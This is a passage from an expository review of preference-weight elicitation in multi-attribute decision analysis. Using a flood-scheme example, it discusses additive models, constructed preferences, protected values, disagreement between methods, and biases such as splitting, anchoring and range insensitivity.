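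The same ideas apply to attitudes to risk. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, ask about the outcome whose utility is most uncertain. If the utility of protecting 600 homes could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the analyst would offer a choice between protecting 600 homes for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of protecting 1,000 and a 0.3 chance of protecting 200. Either answer halves the range. Chen, Liu and Xu stress that long questionnaires take time and can make the answers worse.

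### When no weights fit

Sometimes no set of weights can explain all of a person's choices. In November 2026, Pan and colleagues reported testing for this in 80 people who had compared pairs of language model responses. The evaluators had said which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which was better overall. For each evaluator, the researchers took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and looked for weights that would explain all the overall preferences.

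For two of the 80 evaluators, no additive weights could account for all their choices. With up to eight comparisons each, the number rose to four. This happens, for example, if someone prefers a response that is slightly more helpful but slightly less truthful, then makes the opposite choice when the same trade-off comes up again. The evaluator may have made a mistake, cared about something outside the three criteria, or had preferences that no weighted sum can represent.

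Two in 80 is a low rate, but the test gave people few chances to contradict themselves. It used only 180 comparisons, just over two per person, and 14 evaluators' answers gave no information about their weights.

Even when compatible weights were found, their predictions were sometimes wrong. The inferred weights predicted the preferred response in 110 later comparisons that could not have been predicted without them. The evaluators had expressed an overall preference in 106 of these, and the predictions were wrong in 16 of the 106, or 15 per cent. When one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on some, so that no weights were needed, the error rate was 0.7 per cent.

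That low rate depended on using each evaluator's own scores. In a separate test on 2,707 comparisons that needed no weights, Pan and colleagues replaced those scores with the average of three other people's, and the error rate rose from 0.6 to 28.8 per cent. An analyst who infers weights from one person's choices and another person's scores may therefore mistake a disagreement about the options for a difference in weights.

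## What do the methods assume about the people they question?

A few of the evaluators in Pan and colleagues' study made choices that no additive weights could explain. A weighted sum can represent only preferences with a certain structure, and every method described so far assumes some of that structure.

### Complete, transitive and stable preferences

Most of the methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. These preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Morton imagines a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. No analyst could assign scores that match these preferences, because tea would have to score higher than itself.

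Completeness is a strong assumption, because people can't always rank two options or judge them equally good. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe someone who feels that candidate A is to some extent better than B, and B to some extent better than A, and can't turn these feelings into a preference or into indifference. An analyst can detect this by slightly improving one option. If the flood stakeholder were truly indifferent between two schemes, they would prefer whichever one was changed to protect five more homes at no extra cost. If they still can't choose, their indifference point of 680 homes is only one number from a range they can't narrow.

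The methods also require that a person's preferences not depend on how the analyst describes the options or asks the question. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls this invariance.

Finally, people have to understand the attributes. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, recommend leaving the science to experts. For a polluted lake, experts would estimate how many dead fish wash up on each acre of beach, and stakeholders would only judge how bad that is.

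Beyond these shared assumptions, the methods make different demands.

| Method | What the person must be able to judge | What their preferences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Swing ratings | How many times better one improvement is than another | Difference independence |
| MACBETH | How large an improvement is, in words | Difference independence |
| Trade-off questions | When two options are equally good | Mutual preferential independence |
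| Even swaps | When two options are equally good | No independence condition, if the person keeps the whole option in mind |
| AHP, best-worst method | How many times more important one objective is | An additive model |
| Choice experiments, UTA | Which whole option is better | Usually an additive model |

Some methods make more allowance for imperfect answers than others. The logit model allows for random mistakes, and the intervals that Troffaes and Sahlin use let people answer a comparison with a range instead of an exact value.

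### When does a weighted sum fit?

Weights in an additive model are compensatory. As Sun and colleagues explain, a better result on one attribute can offset a worse result on another. For the flood stakeholder, protecting 320 more homes makes up for destroying the whole wetland.

The methods also assume that attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that whenever options differ on only some attributes, a person's preferences between them do not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more attributes, this condition and some technical ones guarantee that a weighted sum can represent the person's ranking. Keeney and Nair's nuclear team tested the condition for one pair of attributes with their repeated question about salmon. Similarly, the flood stakeholder should find saving 20 million euros as good as protecting 480 more homes, whether both schemes destroy 40 hectares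 of wetland or none.

With only two attributes, there is no other attribute to vary, so the analyst needs a different test. Morton explains one, the Reidemeister condition, which uses four comparisons. Suppose that, for a stakeholder, going from 200 protected homes to 320 exactly makes up for a rise in cost from 10 to 15 million euros, and also for a rise from 25 to 30 million. If going from 600 homes to 720 exactly makes up for the rise from 10 to 15 million, then in an additive model it must also exactly make up for the rise from 25 to 30 million.

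Morton's house buyer might fail this test. If the house is cheap, extra space lets him throw parties. If it is expensive, he can't afford parties, and the extra space only means more cleaning.

Difference independence requires that the size of an improvement in one attribute not depend on the levels of the others. To test this, the analyst can ask whether saving 20 million euros would be a bigger improvement for a scheme that protects 1,000 homes than for one that protects 200. If the stakeholder says yes, their swing ratings depend on the levels at which the other attributes start.

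Preferences can satisfy one condition and fail the other. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which Morton describes as length of life multiplied by a factor for its quality. Ten extra years are worth ten units in full health but only five at half quality, so difference independence fails. An analyst could still rank lives by adding the logarithms of length and quality, as long as neither is zero.

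### What to do when attributes interact

Suppose the town adds a fourth attribute, the length of a footpath through the wetland. A stakeholder might pay 2 million euros for the path if the wetland survives and nothing if the scheme destroys it. The trade-off between the path and money then depends on the wetland, so mutual preferential independence fails.

The simplest remedy is to redefine the attributes. Gregory and colleagues advise analysts to probe for independence often, because its absence may mean that an attribute is missing. Here the missing attribute is recreation. The town could replace the length of the path with the number of visits to the wetland each year, and use hectares only to measure the value of the habitat. Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) agree that a good choice of attributes can strengthen independence, but point out that the stakeholders decide which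 attributes to use.

Another remedy is to set a minimum level. If stakeholders think no saving could justify losing more than 25 hectares, the town can exclude scheme B and apply weights to the others. The analyst must then adjust the weights to the narrower range that remains. A strict limit treats losses of 24.9 and 25.1 hectares as completely different, which few people would defend. The analyst should therefore ask about schemes just above and below it.

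The analyst can also change the formula. The multiplicative form needs only one extra constant, but it makes all the attributes interact in the same way. The multilinear form is more flexible, but it has a constant for every combination of attributes. With n attributes there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 constants, which is 7 for three attributes and 2,047 for eleven. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) suggests that analysts often avoid eliciting so many constants by using a simpler form, even when the evidence is against it.

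*A new Ordinal Regression procedure for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2023) uses one possible compromise to compare plans for a sustainable village. It adds a criterion that equals 1 if a plan's facilities reinforce one another and 0 otherwise. It then combines the criteria with a Choquet integral, a formula that gives weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones.

### Stakeholders who rejected the additive model

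In their study of the Bochum campus, Bergup and colleagues tested whether stakeholders accepted compensation, meaning that strength on one objective can make up for weakness on another. Besides asking for swing weights, they described hypothetical energy systems with different strengths and asked whether the stakeholders found them equally good overall.

A flood version of this question would compare two schemes. The first protects 600 homes, costs 20 million euros and destroys 20 hectares. The second protects all 1,000 homes but costs 30 million euros and destroys all 40 hectares. With straight-line value functions and weights of 0.50 for homes, 0.30 for cost and 0.20 for land destroyed, both schemes score 0.5. These weights imply that the stakeholder is indifferent between the schemes, so a clear preference for the first, more balanced one contradicts them.

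The Bochum stakeholders largely rejected the implications of the additive model. They accepted less compensation than it assumes, so Bergup and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted power mean:

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, this is the additive model. Lower values of γ penalize options that do badly on any attribute. Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2, which would change the choice of flood scheme.

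| Scheme | Additive model (γ = 1) | Power mean (γ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.570 | 0.491 |
| C | 0.556 | 0.555 |
| B | 0.548 | 0.459 |

Scheme C now wins easily because it has no serious weakness.

Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, had met similar resistance when they interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer about restoring rivers. The experts recommended multiplying scores instead of adding them in 76 per cent of cases and chose curved value functions for 81 per cent of the attributes. Both studies involved researchers from the same Swiss institute, Eawag, so similar results from other groups would make the finding more convincing.

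It isn't clear how much of the additive model the Bochum stakeholders were rejecting. An additive model can also favor a balanced option over a lopsided one if early improvements on each attribute matter more than later ones. Most of the value functions that Bergup and colleagues elicited had this shape, although they assumed straight lines elsewhere. Their power mean also ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum of v^0.2, so it satisfies mutual preferential independence and violates only difference independence.

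This complicates the use of the swing weights, which rely on difference independence. In the power mean with γ at 0.2, moving one attribute from worst to best while the others stay at their worst raises the overall value by that attribute's weight to the fifth power. A stakeholder whose values followed this formula, with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, would rate the flood swings at about 100, 8 and 1. Ratings of 100, 60 and 40 would instead imply weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Bergup and colleagues put their swing weights into the new formula, although people who reject the additive model may not have meant their ratings to be read additively.

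Trade-off questions avoid this problem because people only have to say when options are equally good. *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019) uses such answers to fit value functions of any shape.

### Do people have weights before anyone asks?

Slovic quotes three views of values from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. In the first, people have values as they have a body temperature, and report them with some bias. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people construct their values while answering. Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. In 2006, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published an 810-page book of research on the idea, also called *The Construction of Preference*.

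Much of the evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. In a later experiment, intransitive preferences accounted for only 10 per cent of such reversals, and the other 90 per cent occurred because people's preferences depended on whether the researchers asked for a choice or a price.

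Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by repeating the choices, giving feedback and harshly penalizing inconsistency. Participants may have discovered their real preferences with practice, or they may only have learned to avoid the penalties. A town choosing a flood scheme doesn't get that practice.

Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests which preferences people lack. Participants judged how serious deaths from 34 causes were for society by comparing each with a standard loss, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. The second group's answers should have been 100 times as large, but they were almost the same. For example, one group rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as bad as the standard, and the other rated it 0.89 times as bad. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of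 0.94. People agreed about which deaths were worse and by how much, but had no stable sum of money in mind. The flood stakeholder may likewise have a firmer view of how homes compare with wetland than of what either is worth in euros.

### Can elicited weights be true?

Many researchers who believe that preferences are constructed still support elicitation. Gregory and colleagues want analysts to help people build a defensible set of values rather than try to uncover existing ones. They recommend multi-attribute methods because these break a hard judgement into smaller ones and check the answers against each other. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposes a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in the process. It notes that the right procedure depends on whether the purpose is to design something or to predict behaviour.

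*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports an attempt to apply the code. Participants learned the judgement tasks and practised them on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. Their weights appeared free of a known bias towards the most prominent attribute, but only two people, both managers of oyster habitats, took part.

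The objection to this approach is that architects have their own tastes. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who help patients choose a treatment. If the doctor's explanations shape the patient's preferences, the doctor cannot claim to be simply following those preferences, and has to take care not to dominate the patient.

A weight of 0.30 on cost can mean something different under each of these views. If the stakeholder had a preference all along, 0.30 is an estimate of it and could be too high or too low, even if they accept the number. If they constructed the preference in response to the question, there is no earlier preference for 0.30 to match, and getting a different weight from another method is not necessarily an error. If elicitation helped them form a considered view, 0.30 is a judgement they have reason to stand by, though it can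 still be poor if they misunderstood the range of costs or didn't see what the weight implied.

The evidence best supports the view that people bring real concerns to the interview and make some stable comparisons, but often form an exact exchange rate between unfamiliar goods during the questioning. Slovic concludes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." Anyone using elicited weights as a benchmark should therefore know how the analyst obtained them.

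### People who refuse to trade

Some people will not answer a trade-off question. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, study protected values, which people refuse to sacrifice even slightly, whatever the benefit. Taken literally, such a value has an infinite rate of exchange. One person who holds a protected value could decide the outcome for everyone, and two people whose protected values conflict could make any decision impossible. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

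When the ranges are fixed, though, refusing a trade need not imply an infinite value. Suppose the flood stakeholder won't give up 10 hectares of wetland even to move both homes and cost from their worst levels to their best. With straight-line value functions, any weight on wetland above 0.80 would explain this. If they won't give up even one hectare for the same gain, the weight must be above 0.976.

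Baron and Leshner tested how firm such refusals are. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest. On average, the students said the action was never acceptable in 57 per cent of cases. When the interviewer asked for benefits that might justify these actions, the students could think of one about half the time, but they changed only 10 per cent of their refusals. In later experiments, people were less likely to refuse when the harm was smaller or less probable, even though people with protected values often say that the amount makes no difference.

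These results suggest that some refusals are overgeneralizations. But someone who would give up a forest to cure cancer may still be right to refuse every trade that a council could realistically offer. There is also evidence that strong refusals are stable. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values were unaffected by changes in wording that swayed people with few such values.

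A refusal can also express a rule about actions instead of a view about outcomes. Baron and Leshner cite people who would not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase made no difference to any forest. An attribute measured in hectares does not capture such a rule. The analyst could treat the rule as a constraint, but a ban on destroying any wetland would exclude all three flood schemes, and the stakeholder should know that before insisting on the ban.

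Other people object to the question. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey on air quality in which 35 per cent of respondents would not say what they would pay for an improvement or said zero, although they valued it highly on other scales. People may see no reason to pay for clean air they believe is already theirs, or for damage that someone else caused. An analyst who took the zeros literally would wrongly conclude that these respondents didn't care about air quality.

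## How much do the weights depend on the method and the way of asking?

If people form some of their exchange rates while answering, the questions can influence the weights. Researchers test this mainly by giving the same people several methods. They check whether a person's answers within one method agree (internal consistency), whether different methods give the same person similar weights (convergent validity), and whether one method gives similar weights on two occasions (test-retest reliability). All three kinds of agreement can be high even when the weights are wrong, so some studies also compare the weights with an outside standard, such as experts' weights or quantities the researchers already know.

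### The same people, several methods

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991), 200 people weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. They used ratio judgements, swing weighting, trade-off questions and pricing out, and no method did well on every test.

Trade-off questions had the worst internal consistency, meaning that people's rankings of the attributes agreed least well with their numerical answers. Ratio judgements and swing weighting were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other. Pricing-out weights did not correlate with those from any other method, but they came closest to weights that managers at the US Department of Energy had given. Ratio and swing weights did so poorly on this comparison that Borcherding and colleagues doubted whether they were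 useful. They recommended that analysts help people resolve inconsistent trade-off answers during the interview, and also use pricing out.

However, the managers are a questionable standard. They were different people with different responsibilities, so a participant could disagree with them and still have accurate weights. Similar questions could also produce similar weights in both groups, even if the groups valued different things.

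*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports more encouraging results from a larger experiment with 407 people recruited over the internet, most of them students. Each participant named three jobs they might take, chose two to five attributes, such as salary, and rated the jobs on each one. The participants then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off questions and AHP, in random order.

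All five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56 per cent. Any two of the methods other than AHP agreed on the best job for 80 to 86 per cent of participants.

Much of this agreement comes from the design. Participants ranked the attributes once, before using any method, and the researchers used that ranking to word the later questions. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen calculated weights from the ranking alone, using the centroid formula, those weights led to the same job choice as each of the four methods for 76 to 78 per cent of participants. The numerical answers therefore added only a few percentage points of agreement. Participants also completed the experiment in about 30 minutes on average, so they may have remembered their earlier answers.

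The weights differed more than the choice of job did. The next table shows the average ratio of a person's largest weight to their smallest. The AHP figures are for people who did not see the ranges while answering the AHP questions.

| Method | 3 attributes | 4 attributes | 5 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 2.75 | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| Direct rating | 3.08 | 3.84 | 3.93 |
| Trade-off questions | 2.82 | 4.43 | 4.78 |
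| SMART | 5.45 | 6.09 | 6.19 |
| AHP, 1 to 9 scale | 6.04 | 6.76 | 7.08 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 3.60 | 6.10 | 5.61 |

Direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions gave weights that did not differ reliably, but SMART and the standard AHP scale gave much more uneven ones. A correlation can miss this difference. The flood stakeholder's weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, although homes count 2.5 times as much as wetland in the first set and only 1.1 times as much in the second.

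Consistency can also mislead. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked more trade-off questions than they needed, and the 36 of 373 people who answered with perfect consistency had all said that every attribute was equally important. Another 35 gave an answer that implied a weight of zero for some attribute. Average inconsistency in the trade-off answers, on a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1, rose from 0.15 with three attributes to 0.29 with five.

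Both experiments used questionnaires, with no analyst to discuss the answers. Zheng and Lienert (2018), in *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, instead interviewed ten people face to face about a real decision on wastewater systems in Switzerland. In the first interviews, the researchers obtained weights directly by combining SMART and swing weighting. In the second, the same people compared pairs of hypothetical systems, and the researchers used a UTA method to infer weights and value functions for 19 objectives.

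The two methods favoured similar options among the six real ones, but some individuals' preferences differed considerably between the interviews. Zheng and Lienert attribute this largely to people forming their preferences as they went along. The design can't separate that explanation from others, because each method was used in a different interview and because comparing whole options may leave many of the weights on the 19 objectives undetermined.

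### Do the weights last?

Weights can change over time even when the questions stay the same. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, repeated swing weighting and the combination of SMART and swing with several stakeholder groups in another study of Swiss water infrastructure. Weights changed under both methods, but less under swing weighting, which people found slightly harder.

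The broad priorities were more stable. Under every procedure, people gave more weight to protecting the environment and having a system that worked well than to cutting costs. An unconventional decentralised system ranked first or second out of six in 92 per cent of the surveys and interviews. This is reassuring for the decision, but ranking first or second is a lenient test, and a strong option can stay near the top even when the weights change a lot. The ranking of the flood schemes would be much less stable, since the best and worst differ by only 0.02.

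Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, gave the same people the same choice sets three times over two years. People were more consistent in the choices they felt more certain about, so an analyst could ask people how sure they are and go back over the answers they doubt. But repeated choices are an imperfect guide to whether weights are stable, because a tiny change in weights could switch someone's choice between two flood schemes they value almost equally, while a large change might not affect an easy choice.

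### When numbers only express a ranking

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think the methods disagree mainly because people choose their answers from a small set of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44 per cent did. Such answers may show how people rank the attributes without showing much about how much they differ in importance.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an example with four attributes. In SMART, someone working up from 10 might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, the same person, with the same preferences, might work down from 100 and answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. Both sets of answers rank the attributes in the same order, but the top attribute gets a weight of 0.50 with SMART and 0.29 with swing weighting, while the bottom one gets 0.07 with SMART and 0.21 with swing weighting.

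The AHP answers are more direct evidence. About half of the participants in the internet experiment used Saaty's numbers, and the others used the balanced scale, which converts "strongly more important" to 2.33 instead of 5. People who paid attention to the ratios should have chosen stronger phrases on the balanced scale. Instead, "strongly more important" made up 22 per cent of the answers on one scale and 18 per cent on the other, and "extremely more important" 6 and 7 per cent.

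Changing the numbers behind the words changed the weights. On the standard scale, people's most important attribute had on average 3.8 to 3.9 times the weight of their second most important. On the balanced scale the ratio was 2.2 to 2.4, closer to the 1.2 to 1.8 that the other methods gave. The balanced scale also matched the other methods on the best job for 82 to 89 per cent of people, up from 75 to 82 per cent on the standard scale.

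Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also point out that the largest ratio grows with the number of attributes. Someone who rates two attributes 100 and 80 may rate a third 50, which raises the largest ratio from 1.25 to 2. This growth is weaker evidence for their explanation, because a longer list is also more likely to include something the person cares little about.

### Too little adjustment for ranges

When an attribute's range shrinks, people tend to keep most of the old weight, probably because they start with a general sense of how important the attribute is and only partly correct it for the amounts in the question. Von Nitzsch and Weber measured this with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if people adjust their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust at all.

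*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results of eight studies, none of which found full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber's average index was 0.34. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that the method made a large difference. The index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer suggested that people take more account of ranges when they have to compare amounts of different attributes.

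Even the better figures may not be good enough for a close decision. In the earlier example of the capped flood budget, now with the cost of scheme C cut to 18 million euros, the cost rating should fall from 60 to 30. C beats A only if the rating falls to about 35 or lower. The stakeholder therefore has to make at least 82 per cent of the required adjustment, and someone who makes 78 per cent will choose A.

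Monat illustrates the problem with three cars priced at 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If price is scored from 0 to 10 over that 200-dollar range, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is never better than its rivals on the other criteria and is usually worse. A full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.179. With an index of 0.62, Monat calculates that the weight falls only to 0.507, and the cheapest car still beats the most expensive by about 5.1 to 4.9.

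Monat proposes that the analyst set each scale by the best and worst levels the person can imagine and then use ordinary importance weights, so that people no longer have to adjust their weights to the range of the options. On such a scale, the three car prices would get almost the same score, so price would hardly affect the choice. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no sensitivity to ranges in five of six experiments, which gives the proposal some support. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew. This fits the idea that people usually have a range of their own in mind.

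But the wide scale works only if the importance weights refer to the same wide range. If the swing question also uses that range, each weight matches its own scale, so combining wide scales with swing weights does not correct for the range twice, contrary to what Monat argues.

### Splitting bias and the pull towards equal weights

An objective often gains weight when an analyst divides it into parts. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this splitting bias by supposing that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes they are shown, then adjust too little towards their own preferences.

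Suppose the flood stakeholder starts from equal weights and moves only halfway to their true ones. With three attributes, homes get a weight of 0.417 instead of 0.50, and scheme A beats B by 0.62 to 0.49. The analyst then replaces "homes protected" with the numbers protected in three equally important districts. There are now five attributes, so each starts at 0.20, and the three districts end up with a combined weight of 0.55. If each scheme has the same score in every district, B beats A by 0.58 to 0.54.

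Jacobi and Hobbs built a model that estimates this pull toward equal weights and corrects for it. They applied it to weights from employees of an electric utility. The correction depends on people actually starting from equal weights. Some may instead give more weight to an objective that has been split into parts because seeing the parts listed reminds them of consequences they had overlooked. Correcting their weights would remove a real concern.

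Group averages can also misrepresent the bias in individuals' weights. In one case that Pöyhönen reports, an objective's average weight was about 0.5 when people weighted it as a single heading and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts. Yet one of them gave it almost the same weight both ways, 0.77 as a heading and 0.79 in parts. For others, dividing an objective reduced its weight.

Formulas that use only a ranking can produce splitting bias even if the person makes no mistake. With three flood attributes, the centroid formula gives cost a weight of 0.278. If the analyst divides cost into construction and upkeep, the stakeholder would rank the swings in the order homes, construction, wetland, upkeep. The formula would then give construction 0.271 and upkeep 0.063, raising the total weight on cost from 0.278 to 0.333.

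Training helps some people avoid splitting bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, taught students and local residents about weighting and then had them weight the effects of regulating a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The total weight the residents gave an objective grew in proportion to its number of parts, roughly as if they had given every part the same weight. This is a serious problem for the method because public decisions need residents' weights. Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest designing the list of attributes so that no objective has many more parts than the others.

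### Anchoring

People's estimates often stay too close to a number they have just seen or started from, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, people who had read that the Mississippi was more than 200 miles long estimated its length at 699 miles on average, while those who had read that it was less than 20,000 miles long estimated 10,021.

Anchoring could also help explain why people's weights tend to be too equal. Anyone who stays too close to the starting number in SMART or swing weighting will give all the attributes similar ratings. Jafar Rezaei tested both methods in 2021 on a task with known true weights. People gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones under both methods.

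Trade-off questions have no rating to start from, but people still have to adjust an attribute upwards from its worst level. Sun, Maarten Kroesen and Rezaei tested whether the resulting weights depend on the reference attribute, which appears in every comparison. They recruited 440 people online in six European countries and analysed the 336 complete and valid responses.

Participants imagined choosing an apartment based on monthly rent (600 to 1,500 euros), commute (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Each person ranked the three swings by importance, and 85 per cent put rent first. They then answered three trade-off questions, one for each pair of attributes. Sun and colleagues also elicited each person's value functions so that they could convert the answers into weights.

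Two of the three answers are enough to calculate the weights, and consistent answers would give the same weights whichever of the two attributes is the reference. If people adjust too little, the middle attribute should get a lower weight when the reference is the most important attribute than when it is the least important one.

The average weights followed this pattern. The best-worst trade-off method, which uses all three answers, gave a compromise.

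| Attribute, by each person's own ranking | Most important as reference | Least important as reference | Best-worst trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Changing the reference moved the average weight on the middle attribute by 0.059 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.038 to 0.080). It moved the average weight on the most important attribute by 0.040 (0.015 to 0.065) and on the least important by 0.019 (0.005 to 0.033). Some people's weights changed much more than the average. One participant's weight on the middle attribute changed by 0.655.

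The difference comes from inconsistencies between a participant's answers. A more typical participant's answers made rent worth 2.4 times as much as the commute, and the commute worth twice as much as the distance to the shops. Rent should therefore have been worth 4.8 times as much as the distance to the shops, but the direct comparison gave 4. As a result, the weight on the commute was 0.250 with rent as the reference, 0.286 with the distance to the shops as the reference, and 0.264 under best-worst trade-off.

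To see whether such differences matter, Sun and colleagues simulated 100 sets of five apartments, none of them better than another on everything, and ranked each set with every participant's weights. The rankings from the two reference attributes had an average Kendall correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If there are no ties, about 15 per cent of pairs of apartments were ranked in opposite orders. The rankings from best-worst trade-off correlated more strongly with each of these, at 0.81 and 0.87.

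Sun and colleagues conclude that best-worst trade-off reduces anchoring bias, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the reference attribute matters. They calculated the best-worst weights from the same answers as the other two sets, so a result between the two extremes follows largely from the arithmetic. With three attributes, the best-worst weight on the least important one must equal its weight in one of the other two sets. For the most important attribute, the average best-worst weight did not differ significantly from the weight with that attribute as the reference (p = 0.36), although a test of the direction of individual changes did find a difference (p = 0.028). The true weights were not known, so the study could not establish which set was closest to them.

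The experiment also did not vary the starting level, so anchoring isn't the only possible explanation. Suppose someone always chooses a level worth half the full swing because the middle of the scale feels safe. Their weights would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 with the most important attribute as the reference, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 with the least important. These weights differ in the same directions as those in the experiment, even though this person never anchored on the worst level.

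An earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues did vary the starting point in questions about value functions, and different starting points produced different functions. Giving no starting number reduced the bias, and so did countering one anchor with another. These remedies also matter for trade-off weights, because these depend on the value functions.

The status quo can also act as a reference point. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found that a preference for it affected people's weights. Eliciting weights and value functions separately and then combining them still considerably reduced the bias in the final decision, so a bias in the weights does not always carry over fully to the choice of option.

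### Answering in the units of one attribute

Scale compatibility is the tendency to give an attribute more weight when the answer has to be in that attribute's units. It helps explain why many of the casino gamblers chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. A price is a sum of money, so setting one draws attention to the amount a bet could win and away from the chance of winning.

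The same could happen in the flood interviews. The stakeholder's weights imply that protecting 480 more homes is worth 20 million euros. If asked how much they would pay to protect those homes, the stakeholder might give money extra weight and say 15 million, which makes a million euros worth 32 homes. If asked how many homes would justify spending 20 million, they might give homes extra weight and say 400, which makes a million euros worth 20 homes. Asking both questions would reveal the conflict, and the stakeholder could then decide on a figure. Scale compatibility may also be one reason pricing out disagreed with the other methods in the nuclear waste experiment, since people answer every pricing-out question in money.

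In a related bias, the prominence effect, people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths from about 600 to 500 for 55 million dollars, and the other would cut them to 570 for 12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first. Other participants saw the programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Only about 4 per cent of their answers implied that the first programme was better.

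People who choose between options can justify their choice by the attribute that matters most, here the number of lives saved, while people who fill in a missing number have to consider how much of one attribute makes up for the other. Scale compatibility works in the same direction, because the missing number was a cost.

The effect may not be limited to choices. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than direct ratings or swing weighting did, perhaps because people first decide which option they prefer and then adjust the level. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no such difference between trade-off questions and swing weighting, so the difference may depend on how the analyst asks the questions. The size of the effect also matters for studies that judge ratings against choices. If choices exaggerate the weight of the most important attribute and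 ratings understate it, the considered weight may lie between them.

### Is the disagreement too large?

There is good reason to distrust the weights as exact measurements. The ratio between a person's largest and smallest weights can differ by a factor of two between methods, and each of the four methods in the nuclear waste experiment failed at least one test. People also can't easily tell which result is right. Participants in the internet experiment rated their satisfaction with the results from 1 (most satisfied) to 5 (least satisfied), and every method averaged between 2.4 and 2.8.

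Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen are more favourable, arguing that the methods share the same theory and differ mainly in the numbers they prompt people to use, so practitioners can choose any method as long as they watch for this effect. They have good evidence for this in AHP, where people kept choosing the same words after the numbers changed. Their argument can also explain the gap between SMART and swing weighting. It does not explain why people adjust too little for ranges even in trade-off questions, where they answer in euros or kilometres instead of points.

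Their explanation is also a reason to trust the weights less. If a person rates an objective 60 only to rank it second, a weight of 0.30 is more precise than the person's answer. Two methods could agree because both prompt people to use the same round numbers. The similar averages for direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions also don't show that each person gave similar weights under all three.

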